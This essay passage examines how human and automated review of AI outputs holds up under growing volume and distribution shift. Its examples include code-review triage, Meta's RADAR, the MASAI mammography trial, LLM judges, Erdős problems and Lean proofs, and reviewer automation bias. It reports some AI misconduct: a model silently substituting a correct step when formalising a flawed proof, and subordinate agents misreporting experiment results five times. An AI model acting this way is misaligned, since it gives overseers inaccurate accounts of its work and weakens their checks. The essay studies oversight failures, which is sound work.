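Programmers usually propose a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

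The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. These figures cover all pull requests except those from bots, not just the AI-written ones. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, so reviewers don't seem to have singled them out.

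The total amount of human review increased despite automation. If the 89% figure also applied in early 2025, people were reviewing about 2.4 times as many pull requests by the end (3.1 × 68 ÷ 89). At a constant 89%, they would have been reviewing 3.1 times as many, so the drop to 68% saved them about a quarter of those reviews.

Many of the remaining reviews may have been superficial. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. People can approve silently after a careful reading or a quick glance, so the share they examined properly could be well below 68%. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review also took longer, at more than about 73 hours from first commit to merging in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

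The company's totals give a rough idea of how much human review the bots replaced and how much disappeared. At the end, 32% of pull requests had no human review and about 16% had no automated review. So between about 16% and 32% had only an automated review, and up to about 16% may have had no review at all.

It is harder to establish whether the replacement was safe. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Authors of AI-written pull requests opened more bug fixes in the following week than authors of other pull requests, but they also opened more new features by a similar margin. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. But these measures leave out bugs nobody has found yet and code that has become harder to maintain, and the study did not audit pull requests that only a bot had reviewed.

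A benchmark gives some idea of what such an audit might find. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best review agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its five most important comments 71.9% of the time. It identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people found only afterward, so replacing the reviewers with this agent would have let through about a fifth of the bugs they caught but stopped many that they missed. These figures can't show whether the agent or the human reviewers are better overall, because the benchmark includes no bugs that people never found and doesn't count false alarms.

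Those results are probably too optimistic for the company in He and colleagues' study. The agent's recall was only 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, and much of the company's shift to automated review happened before that model came out in February 2026. Yang and colleagues also tested agents on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. More of the bugs there depended on knowledge of the wider project that was not visible in the change itself.

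The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the study weighted its results by contributor. But for contributors it classes as "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

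In a different set of popular projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, and a recorded human review for about 16%. Maintainers may have read some of the others without leaving a comment, so we can't tell from the records how much review the projects dropped.

### Low-risk changes at Meta

Meta's system, RADAR, tries to select the code changes that least need a human reviewer. It first excludes certain kinds of code, such as code subject to financial regulation. A model then estimates the risk that a change will cause a production incident. For changes written by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default, while for some trusted automated sources the safest 50% do. An LLM reads the changes that qualify and must place every part in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of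 at least 8 out of 10. A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer. People also review some of the human-written changes that pass, but after merging.

RADAR merged 331,720 of the 535,290 changes it reviewed. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR-reviewed changes were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But Meta chose these changes because they were low-risk, so they should have had fewer incidents under any kind of review.

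The risk model alone could explain much of the gap. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 6 times the average rate (60 ÷ 10) and the rest at 0.44 times (40 ÷ 90), a 13.5-fold difference even if review had no effect. To measure the effect of removing human review, Meta would have to assign a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers.

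Adams and colleagues offer one piece of more direct evidence. Experts examined all the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the footnote reporting this is ambiguous. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents. It reports that median review time was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes, but its efficiency figures need some caution because it also reports that median time to close a change was over 330% lower, which is impossible.

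RADAR sensibly leaves new kinds of automated change to human reviewers at first. An AI coding tool at Meta works from sets of instructions called runbooks, each for a particular task. Before RADAR can merge changes from a runbook, the runbook needs a 60-day record with no incidents, few reversals and a minimum number of merged changes. Daily limits on each runbook also restrict the damage if its output gets worse. However, the record is tied to the runbook, so it might no longer be a good guide if Meta replaced the model that follows the instructions.

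### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

The MASAI trial provides the strongest evidence on triaging expert attention because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, Transpara software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

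This routing reduced the reading workload by 44%. If a share h of mammograms gets a second reading, radiologists do 1 + h readings per woman instead of 2, and the saving is

(1 − h) ÷ 2

A saving of 44% implies that about 12% of mammograms had two readers, if we ignore any further discussion of difficult cases. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, coverage was zero and the saving could never exceed 50%.

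The first safety analysis covered 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and 2.2% of women in the AI group were called back for more tests, compared with 2.0% in the other group. A later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, an increase of 29%. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful.

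The trial also measured misses well, by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening round. This count serves as an audit sample that covers every woman with a clear result and requires no rereading by experts. It is slow, and some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, though random assignment should make these about equally common in both groups. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was worse by more than a set margin, so the result is good evidence that misses did not increase much, but not that they fell. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also reports a significant 6.7% increase in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, with a specificity of 98.5%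 in both groups.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that, besides triage, Transpara gave radiologists decision support as they read, which may account for some of the benefit. The trial tested the routing and the support together, so it can't show what the routing would have done alone.

It also does not show that the software could clear mammograms without a radiologist. In a comparison of two software versions on past mammograms, version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist would still have read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9. If the software had cleared those by itself, it would have missed about one in eight of the cancers found.

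Random assignment makes the two groups of women in a trial comparable with each other, but not with women elsewhere, who might differ in age or cancer rates and whose clinics might use different scanners. The saving also depends on existing practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that Germany's programme also requires two independent readings, so it has second readings that triage could remove. If a programme uses only one reader, MASAI's routing would add work.

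A software update can change the results even in the same clinic. The newer version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, but the figure for interval cancers barely changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. This update looks like an improvement, but others may not be. A clinic can check a new version or scanner by scoring past mammograms with known outcomes, although this won't show how its radiologists will respond to the scores.

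Results from elsewhere are encouraging but less reliable. One study without random assignment found 17% more cancers with 34% less reading, and another found 18% more cancers. Savings also depend on how a clinic uses the software. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, AI acted as a third reader after two radiologists and could send a mammogram for discussion even if neither had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, but it could not reduce either radiologist's reading.

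### When developers consult experts

Developers who check AI-written text have no equivalent of interval cancers, so they have to decide when to ask experts for new labels. The developers of RecGPT, which recommends products on the Taobao shopping app, ask for them at major version updates. RecGPT uses LLMs to describe users' interests, suggest products and explain the recommendations. An automated judge evaluates this text and helps choose which examples to use for further training. At an early stage, people cut 90,000 generated examples to 19,000 by hand, which was too slow and expensive to continue.

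The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) explains that a fixed judge becomes less reliable because users' behaviour changes, new products appear, and the company revises its criteria. At each major update, experts label recent outputs and developers compare those labels with the judge's verdicts. If the judge has become much worse, they train it further on the new labels. They favour recent labels for common classes, but keep older ones for rare classes so that the judge has enough examples.

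Training the judge on human labels raised its agreement with people about descriptions of users' interests from 68% to 77%. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the original judge flagged about 12% of the descriptions that people rejected, while the trained judge flagged about 61%. People would still have rejected a fifth of the descriptions that the trained judge approved.

Updates are a convenient time for these checks because the model that writes the outputs has just changed. But users and products also change between updates, so a judge could be unreliable for months before the next check. The published account omits the share of outputs that experts labelled and how often they found the judge had become worse, so readers can't tell whether the checks are frequent enough.

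A smaller team made these decisions mostly according to who had time. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed three developers at a university for 12 weeks as they built a chatbot to advise teachers. The developers wanted recordings of real consultations but gave up, partly because recording could damage trust between consultants and teachers. Instead, 18 teaching experts typed replies to a simulated teacher, producing more than 130 conversations. These were too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 artificial ones, which it did not have time to check directly.

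Experts had the most influence on the evaluation criteria. In three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, they revised the developers' draft and compared an LLM judge's scores with their own opinions. They found disagreements but couldn't rerun the judge during the session to see whether new wording helped, so most of their edits were minor. Several had trouble remembering that they were there to improve the judge's criteria, not the chatbot.

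The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but reading whole conversations and justifying every score was too tedious. The developers took over the rating because they thought the workshops had taught them how an expert would decide, and they used the LLM judge to compare models. They adjusted its prompt until its rankings were closer to the experts' and their own, although small changes to the prompt could still change the scores.

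This arrangement saved a good deal of expert time, since the workshops took only nine expert-hours in total. But Szymanski and colleagues describe no later test of whether the developers' ratings matched the experts', and the developers did not refer cases to the experts on the basis of uncertainty or unfamiliarity. The developers also tended to discount criteria on which most answers got perfect scores, because these did not help them tell models apart. If a later version of the chatbot began to fail on one of those criteria, the team might no longer be checking it.

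## Expert review of AI-produced mathematics, research and security reports

An operator who checks advertisements or code changes can collect thousands of labelled cases that resemble the next one. There is no such collection for solutions to an open problem, because experts have not yet confirmed any solution as correct.

Such outputs can also look convincing at first. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, tested AI systems on ten research-level problems. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned some solutions that had seemed credible. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

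### Seven hundred Erdős problems

A website run by Thomas Bloom lists more than a thousand conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 that the site still marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the team could not have read 700 answers. It relied on a verifier inside Aletheia, a model that assesses proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

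| Stage | Number left | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 | the website |
| Answers that might be correct | 212 | Aletheia's verifier |
| Answers clear enough to grade | 200 | mathematicians |
| Technically correct | 63 | mathematicians |
| Correct answers to the question intended | 13 | specialists |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 | specialists, after searching the literature |

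If the team had accepted the verifier's verdicts without review, the selective risk would have been 68.5%, since 137 of the 200 gradable answers had fundamental flaws. The verifier was still useful for deciding what to read, because it cut the number of answers by 70%. The mathematicians read about 16 answers for each one that correctly addressed the intended question. Without the verifier they would have read about 54, assuming it discarded no such answers. The study gives no count of correct answers among the 488 that the verifier did not pass, so its recall is unknown.

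The human reviewers also worked in tiers. Mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the relevant areas first made quick and sometimes noisy judgements, which left 27 candidates for the specialists. The final count includes 63 correct answers, so the first readers must have set aside at least 36 correct ones, presumably because those answers missed the point of the question.

Fifty answers were correct but mathematically meaningless, usually because Aletheia had picked the wrong meaning of a technical term. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two operations, and Aletheia had not received the website's list of conventions. Other problems contained mistakes that made them too easy. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as stated on the website, which was fairly hard and had been copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that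 Erdős himself had misstated the problem.

Even a perfect check of correctness would therefore have left the mathematicians with 63 answers to read, about five for each of the 13 they wanted. The team spent the most time establishing what each problem meant and whether someone had already solved it. Aletheia had found a published solution to five of the 13, and for three more it wrote its own proof but people later found an earlier one. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had settled one of these problems, though the paper's authors seemed unaware that they had answered a question of Erdős's. As the search went on, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five, which the researchers treat as an upper limit.

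In their experts' opinion, none of the five would merit a research paper on its own. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing the source. An expert can find such a source by searching, but a failed search does not prove that none exists.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write both a theorem and its proof. A small core program checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules. This program was not trained on examples, so it has no training distribution to depart from and no confidence threshold to calibrate. It is as reliable on a new theorem as on one from a school textbook. Apart from a possible bug in Lean itself, the main risks are that the proof adds its own axioms or uses "sorry", a keyword that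 lets an unfinished proof through. A program can check for both. The factor-two limit is looser when checking is much easier than doing the task, and Lean is an extreme example of this.

Lean almost never accepts a false theorem, but it may leave many true ones uncertified. A failure to compile is therefore much weaker evidence than a success. A correct argument may be hard to translate, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues note that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, which limits the results that a formal proof can build on.

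People still have to read the formal statement. If someone mistakenly defines a type of object that cannot exist, every claim about those objects is true, and Lean will accept a proof of any such claim. Erdős misstated the question in problem 75, and Lean could have certified the solution to that misstated version.

Lean does not test for novelty either. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems in January 2026 and that Harmonic's Aristotle system formalised the proofs in Lean. One of them, problem 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aletheia had found the same counterexample.

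Formal proofs can nonetheless save experts a lot of time. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published a 249-page document of ten results, each accompanied by a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). To trust that the theorems are true, a mathematician needs to check the formal statements and the definitions they use, but not every argument in the document.

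That does not make the written arguments correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why with a simple example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1 and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct one without saying so. Lean accepted the result, so the theorem is true, but the proof submitted for checking is still wrong.

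In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17. Bastounis and his coauthors compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they differ. One estimate in the paper needs four more derivatives of its input than of its output, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Another bound differs in both content and proof.

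The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. The difference between the paper and the Lean code matters most to mathematicians who want to use an intermediate result. Someone who builds on the four-derivative estimate relies on a step that Lean has not checked.

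Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate all mathematical prose. People can still compare a particular paper with its code, and models can help. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that they were worried about one lemma, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes and gave the relevant lines. The answer was useful because a person could confirm it by checking those lines.

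### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* relays a report that a single agent produced nearly every result in response to a single prompt.

| Stage | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
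| Results the company chose to publish | 722 manuscripts in 372 groups |
| Main results with a Lean proof | about 42% |
| Manuscripts that outside experts have fully checked | no public count |
| Withdrawn by the next day | 3 |
| Revised | 14 others |

OpenAI selected the results it judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In the Erdős study, specialists judged significance after grading, and the researchers published the number of failures. OpenAI's figures do not show how many of the remaining problems the model got wrong, left unanswered or solved in a way that nobody found interesting. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos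 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The three withdrawals came from one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit. If the audit found it, the withdrawals are very weak evidence of how closely outsiders have read the remaining manuscripts.

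Three of the 722 have been withdrawn (0.4%), but this can't be used to estimate the error rate because nobody has reported checking all the others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof, which is about 216 results if each of the 372 groups has one main result.

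Experts could estimate the error rate without older cases by checking a random sample from the release. But if they checked 20 of the 216 and found no mistakes, the upper 95% confidence limit would still allow for nearly 30 errors among the others. Even a precise error rate would be of limited use to a mathematician who wants to rely on a particular theorem.

Reading the manuscripts can be slow and sometimes fruitless. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The article's author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its response described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Without a specific error that someone can confirm, that response is no better evidence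 than the manuscript's claim to be correct. Opinions of the writing vary. Infobae quotes one mathematician who called some of the texts AI garbage and another who thought the papers he had looked at were better at citing other people's work.

For three further results, announced on 26 October, OpenAI arranged some of the expert checking itself. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* describes three different procedures:

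- OpenAI released a proof in geometry and analysis directly, with no group assigned to review it.
- It published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast algorithms can be, together with a Lean proof. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining it with a third computer scientist. They are unpaid and have stressed that their participation does not certify the result.
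- It gave a proof about quantum field theories to five physicists before releasing it in full.

The third proof runs to 1,147 pages, and the physicists want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it, according to Hindustan Times. Until then, no other expert can look for mistakes. The day before, an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consults had advised companies not to choose in advance who sees results first. Its reasons included unequal access, biased selection and the risk that a company would use the reputations of the people it chose to gain credibility. The physicists may well be the right people to judge the proof, but their approval would be stronger evidence if others could check it too.

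### Research that has no proof to check

Most research, including most AI research, has no equivalent of a Lean proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments.

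The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both papers were clear rejections. The human authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The experiments relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and the conclusions went well beyond the results. For instance, after a few signals failed to detect a shift, the second agent concluded that no signal inside the model would work.

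A separate copy of the model had reviewed each draft as a conference referee would. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the experts' objections, including the one about the second agent's unjustified conclusion. But it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones and usually gave a "weak reject", which was too generous. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool's recommendation to accept early drafts.

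The experts read both papers despite the poor automated reviews, so the study is also a very small audit of rejected work. Both rejections were justified, but two cases are not much evidence. Even if the papers were a random sample, the result would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 78% of the papers the automated reviewer rejects are good. Kirgis and colleagues recognise that the reviewer might reject everything. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, so they still had no good paper on which to test the reviewer.

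The experts knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. This could have made them harsher, but their specific objections are persuasive, and the automated reviewer raised several of them too. Ordinary peer review would have been a poor substitute. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees assess the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The experts' long experience with each question made their reviews more informative, but grading in this depth takes days, which is why the study covers only two papers.

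### Reports of security flaws

In a vulnerability report, the sender claims that a program has a flaw that an attacker could use. Anyone can send one to an open-source project. With AI, a sender can write a plausible report in minutes, while a maintainer may need hours to find out whether the claim is true.

Suppose a project receives 200 reports a month, of which 10 describe real flaws. Maintainers who review them all read 20 reports for each real flaw. If they instead require each report to include a test that demonstrates the flaw, and run the test automatically on an isolated copy of the program, they might filter out 160 false reports and one report of a real flaw that is hard to reproduce. They would then read 39 reports to find 9 real flaws, or about four reports for each.

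A successful test shows that the program behaves as the report claims and, like a Lean proof, it does so even when the finding is unlike any seen before. The maintainers must still check that the test uses the program as released, with settings that real users have, just as a mathematician must read the formal statement. They must also decide whether the behaviour is a flaw, how serious it is, and whether someone has already reported it, which is likely when several people run the same model on the same code.

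A model can sort reports by how credible or severe they seem, but it does this by comparing them with past reports. It may put a report of an unfamiliar flaw at the bottom of the list, so maintainers also need to audit a sample of the low-ranked reports.

### Which checks work on new material

Proof checkers and reproducible tests stay accurate on new material because they apply fixed rules to the case itself. The same is true of simpler checks, such as rerunning an experiment or comparing a reported number with the data. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five because it had instructions to check their work. Each check covers only a narrow claim, and someone has to confirm that it is the right one.

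Aletheia's verifier and the AI reviewers estimate what an expert would conclude, based on proofs and papers that people have already judged. These estimates can help experts decide what to read first, but nobody can know their error rate on a new type of work until experts have graded some of it. These systems are more dependable when they identify a specific fault, such as a false factorisation or a missing derivative, because a person can check the fault without trusting the model. To confirm an approval, an expert has to read the whole argument.

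Literature searches can likewise show only that a result is not new. If a search finds an earlier solution, an expert can read it to confirm this, but if it finds nothing, the solution may still be in a paper that uses different terms. No automated check in these cases could establish that a result was worth having. In the Erdős study, only five of the 63 correct answers seemed new, and the specialists did not think any of the five deserved a paper.

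## Human reviewers under changed and growing workloads

The last tier of a cascade is usually a human reviewer, and triage works only if that reviewer is accurate and available. Experiments in radiology and visual search show that reviewers' accuracy depends on how common bad cases are and on the machine output they have already seen. A distribution shift can change both, and can also leave reviewers with more cases than they can read.

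### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At the lower rate, they also spent much less time searching displays without a tool.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs of a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

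Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session. The radiologists doing ordinary screening missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than these six did.

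People do not always miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response, so some misses may be hasty answers. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. All of these experiments used images. Reviewers of text probably also miss a larger share of bad outputs when these are rare, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

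### How triage changes what experts see

In the opening example, 2% of all outputs are bad, compared with 15% of those in the experts' queue and 0.56% of those that the check clears. Triage therefore makes bad outputs more common in the queue and rarer in the audit.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied how a high proportion of cancer cases affects radiologists' readings. Three radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms without knowing that half came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms again with the help of AI software.

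| Reading | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 98% |
| Study, half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The researchers think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and became quicker to suspect it. That is plausible, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of prevalence. The original readings were by different radiologists, who could also see each woman's earlier images and history. Without that information, radiologists may find it harder to recognise a harmless feature that has been there for years.

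If the same thing happens in triage, experts will catch more of the bad outputs in their queue and wrongly reject more of the good ones. But triage might also make them less accurate. The queue contains the harder cases, and people disagreed more about the pairs that Jung and colleagues' cascade left for them. An OOD detector may also fill the queue with harmless cases. If the operator sends all 500 new cases to experts and only 2% are bad, the share of bad outputs in the queue falls from 15% to about 10.5%.

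One kind of failure can also be rare in a queue where failures overall are common. In the opening example, if the operator does not recognise the new cases after the shift, experts see only 10 bad outputs of the new kind among 995. That is about 1%, and Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed 30% of the tools when tools were that rare.

People usually become more reluctant to report a target when it is rare, but they can also stretch a category to include borderline cases as clear examples become rare. Cox (2026) contrasts these two effects in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. Under the second effect, reviewers who see few harmful outputs might start to reject mildly rude ones.

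Missed failures are most serious in the audit, because the operator uses it to estimate how many bad outputs get through. After the shift, a weekly audit of 2,100 cleared outputs should contain about 32 bad ones, and an alarm set to go off at 20 has a 99% chance of being triggered. If the auditors miss 30% of the bad outputs, the expected count falls to about 22 and the chance of an alarm falls to 73%.

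### When the machine gives its opinion first

Reviewers often see the automated verdict before they give their own, and may follow it even when their own judgement would have been better. Psychologists call this automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong more often than those of a good clinical system would be.

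*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment, with nine readers and 20 brain scans, in which experience gave more protection. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among the most experienced.

Automated advice can still improve some decisions. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, radiologists using the software would have recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124. The software also led them to miss 39 cancers they had caught without it, while they caught 16 they had missed. An earlier study had set the software's threshold to match radiologists' specificity in ordinary screening, and the software's advice moved the radiologists back towards the balance of errors typical of that setting. They also read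 faster with the software, taking 13 seconds per mammogram instead of 21.

Studies suggest that people checking AI-written text and AI verdicts miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They were about as likely to notice missing information as wrong information.

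*EduPanel* (2026) describes a similar test in which experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so they were not simply deferring to it. Experts who have already formed an opinion may be less likely to adopt an AI judge's ratings, whether right or wrong.

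Triage often sends experts the cases on which the judge was least confident. Showing experts the judge's verdict is riskiest on these cases. An operator can reduce the risk by hiding the verdict until the expert has recorded an opinion, but then loses some of the time the verdict would have saved.

### A queue near its limit

Suppose the expert team in the opening example works around the clock and can handle 1,100 cases a day. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, handling times vary at random (both with exponential distributions), and the team works through a single queue. The average time from a case's arrival to its verdict, in days, is

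average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

where both rates are in cases per day.

| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 14 minutes |
| 1,050 | 95% | 29 minutes |
| 1,090 | 99% | 2.4 hours |
| 1,450 | 132% | no stable average; backlog grows by 350 a day |

If the team receives 5% more cases, the time to a verdict doubles, because its spare capacity falls from 100 readings a day to 50. If the operator recognises the new cases and sends them all to experts, arrivals rise to 1,450 a day and the team can't keep up. The daily audit of 300 outputs alone would overload the team, because it would raise the load from 1,000 to 1,300 readings a day and the team can do only 1,100.

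A backlog also lasts much longer than the shift that caused it. Two days of 1,450 arrivals each leave 700 cases unread. When arrivals return to 1,000 a day, the team can read only 100 extra cases a day, so it needs a week to catch up.

In the model, people work at the same speed however long the queue is. In practice they may hurry. To read 1,450 cases in the time for 1,100, they would have to spend 24% less time on each. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. An operator who watches only the length of the queue could miss this kind of overload, because reviewers prevent a backlog by looking less closely.

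### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote operator before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the outage caused a spike in these requests and that the backlog delayed replies while cars stood in the road.

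During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to company data cited by city officials (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Other reports give more than 1,500 stalled cars, which may describe the same data differently, since one car can stop more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that a stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections.

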